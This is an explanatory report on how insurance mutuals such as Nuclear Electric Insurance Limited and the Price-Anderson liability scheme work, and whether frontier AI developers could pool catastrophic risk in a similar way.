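# Energy and nuclear industry mutuals as templates for a frontier AI risk pool

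## What an industry mutual is, and why AI developers might want one

An industry mutual is an insurance company owned by the companies it insures, all in the same industry. These companies, called members, pay for the group's losses, mostly through premiums in advance and, if losses are too high, through an extra bill afterwards. When losses are small, the members keep what is left over. American power companies insure their nuclear plants through a mutual called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and oil companies own another, Oil Insurance Limited. Shipowners and some large law firms also have mutuals.

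Since 2025, several writers have proposed that frontier AI developers, the companies that train general-purpose AI models among the most capable available, share their catastrophic risks in a similar way. The idea is attractive because commercial insurers offer these companies far less cover than they could need.

### How a mutual pays its claims

Suppose ten manufacturers own one factory each, and each factory has a 1% chance per year of a fire costing $100 million. Together they lose an average of $10 million a year, but about nine years in ten pass without a fire, and in the other year one of them loses $100 million. The ten form a mutual, and each pays it a premium of $2 million a year. After three years without a fire, the mutual holds $60 million (ignoring expenses and interest) and owes nothing. An insurer's surplus is its assets minus its liabilities, and it absorbs losses larger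 than expected. Here the surplus is the full $60 million. If there were still no fires, the members could vote to pay some of it back to themselves.

In the fourth year, before anyone has paid that year's premium, a factory burns down. The mutual owes $100 million and has $60 million, so it bills the members for the rest, $4 million each. Insurers call this payment a retrospective premium, an assessment or a call. If the owner of the burnt factory can't pay its share, the other nine must pay about $4.4 million each. The power to bill members lets a mutual promise more than it holds in the bank, which keeps premiums low in good years. But its ability to pay claims beyond its own funds depends on the members' finances when it bills them.

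Real policies have a retention, which is the first part of a loss that the insured company pays itself, and a limit, which is the most the insurer pays. With a retention of $10 million and a limit of $80 million, the $100 million fire costs the mutual $80 million. The owner pays the first $10 million and the $10 million that remains after the mutual has paid its limit. The mutual can reduce its share by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A reinsurer might agree to pay the part of any claim above $50 million, which would be $30 million of the $80 million here.

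Insurance also differs by who suffers the loss. First-party cover pays for the insured's own losses, such as a burnt factory. Third-party cover, also called liability cover, pays what the insured owes others, such as neighbours made ill by the smoke.

The arithmetic depends on the fires being independent. If all ten owners had installed the same faulty boiler and all ten factories burned in one winter, the losses would total $1 billion, and each member would owe the others roughly as much as they owed it. Losses that hit several members at once from a single cause are called correlated losses. The mutual can put its surplus and reinsurance toward them, but the members who suffered the losses can't cover the rest by promising to pay one another.

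### Other owners of the same risk

A shareholder-owned insurer raises its capital from investors, who take the profits and bear the losses. It can't ask customers for more money after selling them an ordinary policy. It also insures businesses as different as bakeries, hotels and refineries, so a disaster in one industry affects only a small part of its business. An industry mutual gives up that diversification. In exchange, its members get an insurer that has staff who know their business, owes no profit to outsiders, and won't drop their industry because another line of insurance has become more profitable.

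A captive is an insurer owned by the only company it insures. The owner pays premiums into it and draws on them after a loss. This enforces saving and can give the owner access to reinsurance, but it doesn't by itself spread the owner's losses to other companies. A captive owned by several companies is called a group captive, and it differs from a small mutual mostly in legal form.

A government can also back a risk with taxes or a compulsory levy. It can borrow more than any company can and require everyone to take part. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from very large attacks. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* presents that law as a tool that Congress could adapt to AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation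 and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recommends, among other measures, a staged federal backstop for correlated AI losses too large for private insurers. One objection to a public fund is that taxpayers may end up carrying a risk that private companies created, and that those companies then have less reason to reduce it.

### What insurance does to the care people take

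That objection is about moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else pays part of the loss. A manufacturer with full fire cover may put off replacing its old wiring. Retentions and loss control both exist partly to counter this. Loss control is the inspections, standards and engineering advice an insurer uses to try to prevent losses.

Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier companies to join or stay, and safer ones to leave, when the price does not reflect their risk. If all ten manufacturers pay $2 million, the owner of the safest factory may do better outside the mutual. If that owner leaves, the remaining group is riskier on average, the premium has to rise, and the owner of the next-safest factory starts to consider leaving too. This can happen when a mutual can't tell its members' risks apart, or when it can but members find it awkward to charge a fellow owner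 more.

A company is judgment-proof when it can't pay the full damages it could owe. Suppose a firm with $50 million in assets runs a plant that could do $5 billion of harm to the town around it. The firm can lose only its $50 million, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to spend money on preventing the other $4.95 billion. It also has little reason to buy $5 billion of liability cover, since most of the benefit would go to the town. But if it must buy the cover anyway, and the insurer charges more for a dangerous plant than for a safe one, the premium gives the firm a reason to take the whole harm into account. Much of the hope that insurance could make AI safer depends on this mechanism, which requires an insurer that can tell a dangerous plant from a safe one.

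### Why companies start mutuals

Companies usually start a mutual because commercial insurers have refused to cover a risk or charge more than the companies can afford. To set a price, an insurer wants a record of similar losses, many customers whose losses are independent, and a worst case it can survive. An industry may be too new to have that record or too concentrated to provide enough customers.

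Companies can sometimes operate without insurance, but lacking it can also shut them out of business altogether. CSIS gives the example of Iranian oil exports, which collapsed after the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance in 2012 for the tankers carrying the oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance. Business customers also often refuse suppliers that can't prove they are insured.

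AI is the kind of risk that insurers avoid. Insurers have long judged new risks by nine criteria known as the Berliner framework. CSIS, drawing on a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, reports that generative AI fails three of them outright. The maximum possible loss is too large, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and the insurer can't see what the insured company is really doing. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) also attributes insurers' reluctance to missing data and fear of extreme costs, and adds that fast technical change makes past losses a weak guide to future ones. Insurers had milder versions of these problems with cyberattacks, and CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

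### How much cover AI developers have

The best-known figure is disputed. On 8 October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI, working with the insurance broker Aon, had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Dey (2025), summarising the story for Reuters, noted that another of the newspaper's sources put the sum significantly lower, and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what the lawsuits then pending might cost. In September 2026 CSIS still cited a reported cap of roughly $300 million without mentioning the dispute. It is safest to treat the figure as an upper bound on one company's cover in 2025.

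Even the upper bound of $300 million is small. A month before the story appeared, a federal judge had given preliminary approval to a settlement five times that size, the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay authors whose books it had used in training. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) compared the $300 million with the $60 billion that OpenAI had by then raised from investors. According to Dey, OpenAI had considered setting investors' money aside as self-insurance and had discussed a captive, and Anthropic was already meeting part of its settlement costs from its own funds. A captive would have ringfenced OpenAI's money without adding anyone else's. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the *Financial Times* that insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models.

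A year later, on 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed a draft share prospectus (Form S-1) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The company told investors that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted by Zeballos-Roig (2026) in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Citing the same filing, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance had not paid all of the $1.5 billion settlement.

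Companies that sell shares must disclose what could go wrong, and their lawyers have reason to include every risk because an omission invites a lawsuit. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page prospectus. The warning is therefore not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic knows what cover it holds and its account agrees with what Aon's representative had said a year earlier.

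The ordinary insurance market has meanwhile been pulling back or keeping quiet. On 16 September 2026 Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of the policy wordings that insurers file with state regulators. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes three groups of insurers:

- Some exclude AI. In January 2026 optional clauses came into effect that remove injury and damage caused by generative AI from general policies. They come from ISO, whose standard forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, although RAND has no data on how many insurers have adopted these particular clauses. The insurer Berkley went further and filed an exclusion for practically every use of AI, including a company's own public statements about it.
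- Some offer cover expressly. Munich Re insures both developers and users of AI against faulty output, bias and privacy violations, among other things, and start-ups such as Armilla and AIUC sell policies for AI alone.
- Most are silent. Their policies neither include nor exclude AI, which leaves a claim possible and a dispute over it likely.

RAND inferred the silent group by elimination, so its size is less certain than the exclusions, which are written in the filings. The filings are also limited evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because they come from the "admitted" market, where state regulators supervise standard policies for ordinary businesses. Very large or unusual risks mostly go to specialist insurers outside that market. The filings are better evidence about the developers' customers and about insurers' general appetite for AI risk.

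That appetite seems to be shrinking. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It also cites an April 2026 story in *The Information*, a technology news outlet, which reported that state commissioners had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests for such exclusions. Approval allows insurers to exclude AI but doesn't require it, and some may never do so. In October 2026 John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). According to CSIS, the specialist policies meant to fill the gap have limits of at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. A developer would need thirty $50 million policies to match the one copyright settlement.

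### Whose losses they would be

AI developers have first-party risks, such as a fire in a data centre or the theft of a model, that resemble things insurers already cover. The risk that sets frontier AI apart is harm to third parties: people attacked with a weapon that a model helped to design, businesses that an autonomous system breaks into, and customers who relied on a model that failed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's prospectus on "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Insurance could not compensate the victims of an existential catastrophe, since nobody would be left to pay or collect, so a mutual could help only by making the event less likely.

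Developers' losses so far have been of a different kind. Of 249 lawsuits over generative AI that RAND examined, 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. Of 713 publicly recorded incidents, 599 involved misinformation and deepfakes. Neither count is much of a guide to catastrophic losses, and a pool built for catastrophes might well exclude copyright claims, because copying books for training is a business decision, not an accident. Claims for physical harm are starting to appear. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. In 2025, a Florida jury also awarded more than $240 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driving software.

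Liability to third parties is harder to insure than a building, which has a replacement cost. What a developer owes after a disaster depends on how many people were hurt, how much of the blame courts assign to the developer, and what its contracts say. CSIS observes that AI vendors cap their liability to business customers, which shifts losses to those customers. These caps do not limit claims from people who never signed the contract. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

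The losses could also be correlated. RAND's list of ways AI claims might pile up includes an attack that exploits the same weakness in many systems, the failure of one model on which thousands of businesses depend, and a "legal shock", a ruling that exposes many companies at once to lawsuits over a common practice. The failure of one model might hit its developer very hard and spare its rivals, and a pool can spread that sort of loss. An attack or a ruling that hit every developer together would leave no unaffected members to share the loss.

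Some people who study the market think it can grow out of the shortage. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, sees the exclusions as an opening for specialist insurers and start-ups. He now works for one of those start-ups, AIUC, though he finished the underlying research before joining. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, argues that cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030, but only if the whole industry coordinates. A mutual is one way to coordinate, but it would have to work among a handful of companies that compete for the same customers and guard their methods from each other.

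AI developers have something in common besides the shortage of insurance. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI among the company's risks, even if its own models did no harm. The prospectus also warns that the company could lose ground to competitors if it holds back a model for more testing. Each developer therefore has a reason to care how safe the others are, but also a reason to hurry. This raises two questions for any proposed pool: whether rivals in this position can pool the risk so that the money is there when victims need it, and whether sharing one another's losses would make them safer.

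## Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited: property insurance owned by the power companies

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) writes essentially all the property insurance on American nuclear plants. If its funds ran short, it could bill the power companies that own it for up to ten times their annual premiums, though it has never done so. Plant owners file some of their policies with the US regulator, so anyone can read the terms under which NEIL can bill members or penalise them for poor safety.

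### Two mutuals and an accident

The power companies' mutual, Nuclear Mutual Limited, opened in Bermuda in 1973, before any serious accident at an American commercial reactor. Much of what is public about it comes from *Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited Request for Generic Determinations* (Ripsom 2004), a letter to the regulator from NEIL's general counsel with a report by the rating agency AM Best attached. According to that report, the founders thought that the commercial nuclear insurers charged too much, offered less cover than the plants were worth, and imposed restrictive engineering requirements. The last complaint gives a reason to doubt that a mutual will be stricter than an outside insurer, because the founders partly wanted to get away from an insurer's safety rules.

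In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Marsh's *5 lessons from the three mile island nuclear accident* reports that property insurance limits at the time were $200 million, a small fraction of the clean-up cost, and that many operators had no cover for income lost while a plant stood idle. Marsh, an insurance broker, helped to set up NEIL in 1980, and many of NEIL's first members already belonged to Nuclear Mutual. NEIL's first policies paid the extra expenses that followed an accident. In 1981 it began to sell excess property cover, which starts where another policy reaches its limit, on top of Nuclear Mutual's policies. By 1984 the two companies together offered more than $1 billion per site.

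NEIL and Nuclear Mutual both moved their operations to Wilmington, Delaware, in 1988. At the end of 1997 NEIL absorbed Nuclear Mutual, because it no longer made sense to keep two insurers with nearly the same owners. Nuclear Mutual's members received interests in NEIL based on their old company's net assets.

The accident also led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to require onsite property insurance, now at least $1.06 billion at each reactor site, because it feared that an owner might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own plant. NEIL is currently the only company that provides this insurance. The rule helps to explain why NEIL has been so stable. The owner of an unusually safe plant can't save money by going without cover and has no obvious rival insurer to move to, so the adverse selection that can make a voluntary pool collapse is unlikely to start.

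### Members and votes

Ripsom counted about 70 members in 2004, including every US energy company that then owned or operated a commercial nuclear plant, one Belgian utility and two Spanish ones. To become a member, a company must have a stake in a reactor and buy a member's policy. Some companies that had sold their reactors remained members because they still bought non-nuclear insurance from NEIL. NEIL also insured plants in Germany, Sweden and South Africa whose owners were not members.

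Each member appoints one representative to vote at general meetings. The members elect the directors, receive any money that NEIL distributes, and would divide its assets if it closed. Most directors are senior utility executives, and committees of members' staff advise the board on engineering, insurance and law. So most of the people who approve NEIL's rules work for the companies that have to follow them.

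### What the policies cover

Owners of nuclear plants describe their current NEIL cover in their annual accounts. Duke Energy's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts for 2025, gives these limits for its operating plants:

| Cover | Limit |
|---|---|
| Property damage, decontamination after a nuclear accident, and premature decommissioning | $1.5 billion per plant |
| Additional cover for nuclear accidents | $1.25 billion, which most of Duke's plants share and which does not renew after a loss |
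| Additional cover for non-nuclear damage | $750 million, at two plants only |
| Lost output after a major accident | $490 million per plant |
| Terrorism | $3.2 billion for all attacks on NEIL's members within 12 months, or about $1.8 billion if the damage is not nuclear |

After a waiting period, the cover for lost output pays the full weekly limit for a year. It then pays 80% of that limit if a nuclear accident caused the outage, or 60% if other damage did. If the weekly limit were $3.5 million, for example, the owner would receive $182 million in the first year of payments after a nuclear accident and reach the $490 million cap after another 110 weeks.

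NRC rules require a reactor's owner to spend its property insurance payout first on making the reactor safe and stable, then on decontamination. Only what remains can go towards repairing the plant or closing it down, so public safety takes priority over the owner's interests, although the payout legally belongs to the owner.

The detailed wording is in a policy that NEIL issued to the South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant near the Gulf of Mexico, for the year from 1 April 2014. Clark (2015) sent the policy to the NRC in *Errata* to correct an earlier filing that had attached the previous year's documents. The plant's retention, which NEIL calls a deductible, was $2.5 million for most losses and up to $59 million for storms, floods and earthquakes.

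The policy covers accidents, which it defines as sudden and unforeseeable events. It excludes wear and tear, corrosion, metal fatigue and the cost of correcting a faulty design, but covers a separate accident that follows from one of these. It also excludes war.

NEIL deals with correlated losses mainly by capping its total payment for a single event. If one earthquake, flood, storm or release of radioactivity damages several insured plants, NEIL pays no more in total than the largest limit on any one of them, and the owners divide that sum in proportion to what each would otherwise have received. Suppose an earthquake causes $1.5 billion of covered damage at one plant and $750 million at another, and each has a limit of $1.5 billion. NEIL pays $1 billion to the first owner and $500 million to the second, and the owners bear the remaining $750 million. The terrorism limit works in a similar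 way. These clauses protect NEIL's solvency by leaving part of the worst losses with the members who suffered them.

### Harm to people outside the plant

Almost all of this is first-party cover. The South Texas policy has the words "decontamination liability" in its title, but this means the owner's legal duty to make its own plant safe after an accident. The policy excludes damages the owner owes for injuring people or harming property not listed in the policy, so a family that had to abandon a contaminated farm would have no claim under it.

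That family would claim on separate liability insurance. A pool of commercial insurers called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) provides the first $500 million for each operating site, and beyond that a compulsory scheme spreads the cost across all American reactors. NEIL contributes indirectly to the first layer by supplying ANI with what ANI describes as a significant amount of reinsurance. ANI also runs a pool that reinsures some of NEIL's property risks, so each would bear some of the other's losses after a severe accident.

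NEIL has occasionally moved closer to liability insurance. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Nuclear utilities coverage* reported a plan by NEIL and the insurer ACE Bermuda to sell property, outage and third-party liability cover to utilities outside North America. NEIL has since set up a Bermuda subsidiary, Cedar Hamilton, to offer its members specialist insurance, as The Insurer's *Nuclear mutual gets AM Best A rating for new Bermudian E&S carrier* describes. NEIL still mainly pays power companies for damage to their own plants.

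A first-party insurer can have a good reason to prevent harm to outsiders. A meltdown that endangers the neighbours also wrecks an expensive reactor, so NEIL would pay heavily for it even though it owes the neighbours nothing. The link between harm to outsiders and damage to insured property is much weaker for AI. A model that helps someone attack a city may leave its developer's data centres undamaged, and in that case an AI mutual that copied NEIL's policies would owe nothing.

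### How NEIL would bill its members

The South Texas policy had a premium of $4,785,000 and a multiple of 10, so the most NEIL could demand afterwards for that policy year was $47,850,000. In return, NEIL promised to pay up to $1.5 billion for one accident. To fund a loss of that size entirely from calls, it would need the maximum payment on more than 31 such policies.

A call would go as follows:

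1. The board decides that it needs the members' money to pay claims. The decision is the board's alone, but it can call only as much as it needs to cover losses under that year's policies.
2. The board chooses a multiple of up to 10 and applies it to the premium on each of those policies. It can't send the bill to one member and spare the rest.
3. Each member has 20 business days to pay.
4. If some members fail to pay, NEIL can bill the others again without first suing the defaulters. It can repeat this until each of the others has paid its own maximum.
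5. NEIL notifies a defaulting member by registered mail. If the member still hasn't paid 15 days later, its policy ends, but it continues to owe the money.

Suppose that premiums on all policies for the year totalled $200 million and NEIL needed $400 million. The board would charge each member twice its premium, and South Texas would owe $9.57 million. If members that accounted for a quarter of the premiums then defaulted, NEIL would be $100 million short. It would spread that sum over the remaining $150 million of premiums, and South Texas would receive a second bill for about $3.2 million.

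Members remain liable for calls after they leave NEIL. The board can bill for a policy year until six years after it ends, and a member still owes its share even if NEIL has cancelled its policy, suspended its cover or refused its claim because of fraud. Without these terms, members would have good reason to quit as soon as they heard about a large accident at someone else's plant.

The maximum also protects members. South Texas could not owe more than $47.85 million under this policy, however many other members defaulted, although it had a separate excess policy with NEIL. If the calls did not raise enough to cover the claims, the owners of the damaged plants would bear the unpaid losses. State guaranty funds, which pay some claims when an American insurer fails, do not protect NEIL's policyholders.

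### Whether the members could pay

AM Best reported in June 2026 that NEIL's members must keep an investment-grade credit rating, which signals a fairly low risk of default, or provide collateral. Under the South Texas policy, the board can ask a member at any time to show that it could pay a call. The member then has 20 business days to arrange a bank's letter of credit, a financial guarantee or insurance against the call, or to pay a deposit. Unless the board sets a smaller sum, the deposit equals the maximum call, which for South Texas was $47.85 million. NEIL can demand a deposit from one financially weak member without asking the others for anything.

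The policy also allows NEIL's board to borrow from banks, using the right to collect from members as security. Claimants could then receive money before the members had paid, if banks were still willing to lend against the members' credit.

The amounts are large but bearable for big utilities. Duke puts the maximum calls on its three companies at $170 million, $102 million and $1 million. Constellation, another large reactor owner, reports a maximum of about $297 million in its *Commitments and Contingencies* for 2025. Ripsom reported that the maximum call on all members would have raised about $1.7 billion in November 2003. The equivalent today may be near $3 billion, judging by the $309 million of net premiums in Weiss Ratings' *Nuclear Electric Ins Ltd*, a recent but undated profile. This is a rough guess because some of NEIL's premiums come from business on which it cannot make calls.

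AM Best, Duke and Constellation all report that NEIL has never made a call, and Constellation counts from 1973, when Nuclear Mutual opened. This is good evidence that NEIL's own funds have been enough to cover its losses so far, but little evidence of whether members would pay quickly after a catastrophe. The most dangerous case is an accident that damages one plant and leads the government to close many others. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima in 2011. An American shutdown on that scale would cut members' income just as NEIL needed their money, and a utility's credit rating from the year before would be a poor guide to what it could pay.

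### Distributions and the two-loss target

NEIL aims never to need the calls. In its mission statement, NEIL (2025) promises to maintain enough resources to cover "two policy limit losses", meaning two accidents that each require the maximum payout under its policies.

The meaning of "resources" matters because NEIL's surplus and reinsurance might not have covered two full losses in 2003. Its property cover then went up to $2.75 billion per site and its outage cover to about $490 million, so one full loss could cost $3.24 billion. Reinsurers would have paid $1 billion of that. If they had paid the same amount for a second loss, NEIL's share of the two would have been $4.48 billion, about $1.3 billion more than its September 2003 surplus of $3.22 billion.

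NEIL had several ways to fill that gap. It could call up to $1.7 billion from members, but the AM Best report attached to Ripsom's letter gave more weight to the time NEIL would have to pay claims. Cleaning up a wrecked reactor could take as long as ten years, and NEIL would pay the bills as they arrived, while continuing to collect premiums and stopping all distributions. The South Texas policy slows some payments further. If a reactor closes for good after a very expensive accident, its owner can choose to take a sum based on the reactor's remaining value, but NEIL pays at most $350 million of that sum a year for the first five years, with an exception for the cost of protecting the public.

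This works because the bills for a destroyed power plant arrive slowly. Liability claims can also take years, but injured people may need money at once, and a court can order a company to pay a lump sum.

The target looks similar today. Duke's limits for a nuclear accident at one plant still add up to $3.24 billion, including lost output. Two such losses at different companies would total about $6.5 billion before reinsurance. Weiss Ratings puts NEIL's capital at $4.0 billion and its total assets at $5.3 billion. So NEIL could pay for one full loss from its own capital, but for two it would need some mix of reinsurance, future premiums, time and calls on its members.

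NEIL also returns a good deal of money to its members. Constellation received $59 million for 2023 and $44 million for 2024, and estimates its share for 2025 at $114 million. NEIL distributed far more between 1998 and 2002, when it returned $2.38 billion, nearly three times the net premiums it wrote in those years. It could do so because claims were low and decades of premiums had grown in the stock market. In 2002 about half of its investments were still in shares.

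That policy helped reduce NEIL's surplus from $4.9 billion at the end of 1999 to $2.9 billion at the end of 2002. Falling share prices and a change in accounting rules caused much of the drop, but NEIL kept distributing money during it, including $250 million in 2002. The board could have stopped the distributions at any time, which AM Best counted as a strength. But most of the directors work for companies that receive the distributions, and AM Best (2025) gave "an outsized dividend" as an example of what could lower NEIL's rating.

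Recent years have been less profitable. NEIL had an underwriting loss in 2024, which AM Best attributes mostly to wildfires. Those losses presumably came from NEIL's conventional business, not from reactors. The Weiss profile lists a net loss of $27.7 million but does not give the year. AM Best still rates NEIL's financial strength A (Excellent), and in June 2026 it raised the outlook from stable to positive, which makes an upgrade more likely. It puts the balance sheet in its strongest category but calls operating performance "marginal".

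### Inspections and penalties

Although its founders had complained about insurers' engineering rules, NEIL wrote its own. Its loss control standards include "SHALL requirements", the minimum a plant must meet to be insurable. Staff and contract nuclear engineers support the department that works with members to prevent losses. In 2002 a subsidiary inspected the plants, and NEIL used its findings to prevent accidents and set premiums. The subsidiary also assessed the damage after accidents, so it learned what had gone wrong and what to look for at other plants.

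Under the South Texas policy, NEIL may inspect the plant at any reasonable time, though it has no duty to. If it finds that the plant breaks a SHALL requirement, it can send a letter raising the premium, the retention or both, effective on the 31st day. The member can delay the penalty by requesting an exemption, called a variance. If NEIL refuses, the penalty applies from the original date, even if an accident has happened in the meantime. A higher premium also increases the member's share of any call, but not the maximum share.

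NEIL can also suspend cover for the equipment concerned and for any damage that compliance would have prevented. If it finds a dangerous condition, it can ask the member to take the equipment out of service without delay, and can suspend cover immediately if the member refuses. The member can still recover its loss if it proves that the damage was unrelated to the problem. It must still pay any calls while its cover is suspended, so it may have to pay for other companies' accidents without being fully insured against its own.

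A member may also choose not to comply and give up the relevant cover. The South Texas policy has an endorsement that removes fire cover from a list of minor structures, including an oil storage building, a paint building and any combustible trailers or sheds that fall short of the SHALL requirements. This is sensible for minor structures because the owner bears the risk itself and the other members don't have to argue about whether a sprinkler is worth the money.

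NEIL also uses other organisations' judgements. It can suspend cover if the NRC shuts a reactor down, and the policy ties the premium to the worst rating given by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. NEIL's board can also cancel a policy on 60 days' notice. That threat is unusually strong because the NRC requires the insurance and nobody else currently provides it, so a plant owner that lost its cover would soon be in trouble with the regulator. An AI mutual would have no comparable power over its members unless a government or the developers' customers insisted on cover.

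It is hard to tell how much these powers have done for safety. From 1998 to 2002, NEIL's claims and expenses, before distributions, averaged about 29% of premiums, while the industry average was over 100%. Good loss control could explain that figure, but so could strict NRC regulation or luck, since catastrophes are rare enough that five years without one prove little. AM Best's attached report also noted that inspections by regulators and other bodies concentrate on public health and safety. NEIL has its own reason to inspect the parts of a plant that are expensive to lose but unlikely to hurt people nearby, such as the turbines.

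### Large claims and how members settle them

Those parts have produced many of its big losses. The AM Best report lists $88 million for a turbine fire in 1991, $144 million for damage from Hurricane Andrew in 1992, $183 million for a turbine fire and explosion in 1993, and $55 million for a turbine failure in 2001, none of which was a reactor accident.

A larger claim came from Crystal River 3 in Florida. In 2009 workers replacing the plant's steam generators cut an opening in its concrete containment building, and the wall cracked. It cracked again in 2011 during the repairs, and the reactor never restarted. The owner and NEIL disagreed about how much the policies covered and went to mediation. In February 2013 Duke Energy, which had bought the plant's parent company the year before, announced that NEIL would pay $530 million on top of the $305 million it had already paid. The total of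 $835 million was more than four times the 1993 turbine claim.

The South Texas policy, issued 14 months later, pays at most $50 million for damage arising from certain major projects, and replacing steam generators is the first one listed. The limit applies to any damage the owner could have avoided by not starting the project. Under these terms, the owner would receive a small fraction of $835 million for an accident like the one at Crystal River, apart from the cost of protecting the public. The policy does not state the reason for the limit, and NEIL may have had the limit before 2013. But the policy does show that members can't assume NEIL will cover an expensive type of accident on the same terms for everyone.

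The shutdown of San Onofre in California led to another long negotiation. In January 2012 a tube leaked in one of the plant's nearly new steam generators, and inspectors found unexpected wear in many others. Both working reactors stayed shut, and the owners retired them in 2013. In October 2015 Southern California Edison, which ran the plant, announced that NEIL would pay $400 million to settle the owners' claims for the outage. If their policies had wording like that of the South Texas policy, the parties might have disagreed about whether the damage was covered. A tube bursts suddenly, but the wear behind it is gradual, and the South Texas policy excludes both wear and the cost of correcting a faulty design.

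NEIL paid both settlements without calling on its members for more money. The payments came years after the damage. Large utilities could wait, and regulated ones can often recover part of their costs from customers. A company with weaker finances might have accepted a smaller settlement sooner.

The South Texas policy sets out a procedure for such disputes. If the member asks, NEIL must put the case to a panel, normally of five employees from other member companies, which gives a non-binding written opinion. If that does not settle the dispute, arbitrators in New York make a final decision. They cannot apply the usual rule that an unclear clause counts against the insurer that wrote it, because the members' representatives helped write the policy. The proceedings are confidential, but other members can read the arbitrators' decision with the proprietary details removed. The panellists have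 reason to be strict, because a large payment leaves less for distributions to their employers, but also to be generous, because the next claim may come from one of their employers' plants.

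## The shared liability layer for American reactors

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 determines who would pay a family that lost its farm to a reactor accident. If the harm costs more than the $500 million of liability insurance on the site, the country's reactor operators owe an equal share of the rest for each large reactor they run, up to a maximum. Congress decides whether anyone pays for harm beyond that. The family could not claim on its own insurance, because American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents.

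Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act so that accident victims could collect compensation and private companies would build reactors, which they were wary of doing while one accident could ruin them. Congress has extended the law several times, most recently in 2024, and it now runs through 2065.

### The first $500 million

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), the pool that sells this cover, has no capital of its own. Each member insurer takes a fixed percentage of every policy and its premium, and doesn't have to pay for a member that defaults. In *Response Sheet*, Hanson (2021), then the NRC's chairman, approved a draft report to Congress that counted 23 members in 2019. ANI contributed much of the draft's material on insurance, so the draft is more reliable for describing how the pool works than for judging its performance.

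The pool began in 1956 with a limit of $60 million, when no other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million of coverage. That first limit was worth about $546 million in 2019 prices. The limit in 2019, after six decades with one serious accident, was $450 million. Several members left after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and one left after Fukushima, but ANI has never lowered the limit in nominal terms, and it raised the limit soon after Three Mile Island.

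Most of the money now available to victims comes from the operators' promises to pay after an accident.

### What every reactor owes

The second layer is a retrospective premium, so it holds no money until an accident happens. The NRC's regulations, in eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*, set the maximum for each reactor. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from July 2025, counts 95 reactors in the scheme: 94 in operation and one, San Onofre 1, that still takes part. The total for one accident is:

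| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Maximum per reactor | $158,026,000 |
| 95 reactors at that maximum | $15.01 billion |
| 5% surcharge, if a court finds that the harm may exceed the first two layers | $0.75 billion |
| ANI's policy for the site | $0.50 billion |
| **Total** | **$16.26 billion** |

Older totals are lower, at about $10.7 billion in *Senate Report 109-99*, from 2005, and $13.4 billion in the draft that Hanson approved. The NRC adjusts the maximum for inflation every five years, and the total falls by about $166 million, including the surcharge, whenever a reactor leaves the scheme. Some current sources give $15.5 billion because they omit the surcharge.

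The money would arrive slowly because an operator pays no more than $24,714,000 per reactor in a calendar year for one accident. Together, the 95 reactors would supply about $2.35 billion a year, so collecting the full amount would run into a seventh year even at the maximum rate. In the first year after a very large accident, up to $2.85 billion would be available to victims, including ANI's $500 million, unless someone lent money against the later instalments. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the annual cap protects reactor owners but could delay payments to the public. Once payouts exceed 15% of the available funds, a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

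Owners owe the same amount for each reactor, whatever its size or safety record. If an accident does $10 billion of harm, ANI pays $500 million and the owners split the remaining $9.5 billion equally across 95 reactors. They pay $100 million for each reactor, including the one that had the accident.

The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, makes the shared liability plan "available to, and required of," every licensee of a large reactor, so safe operators can neither opt out nor exclude dangerous ones. Reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt. Their owners buy at most $74 million of cover, and the federal government pays for further harm up to a total of $560 million.

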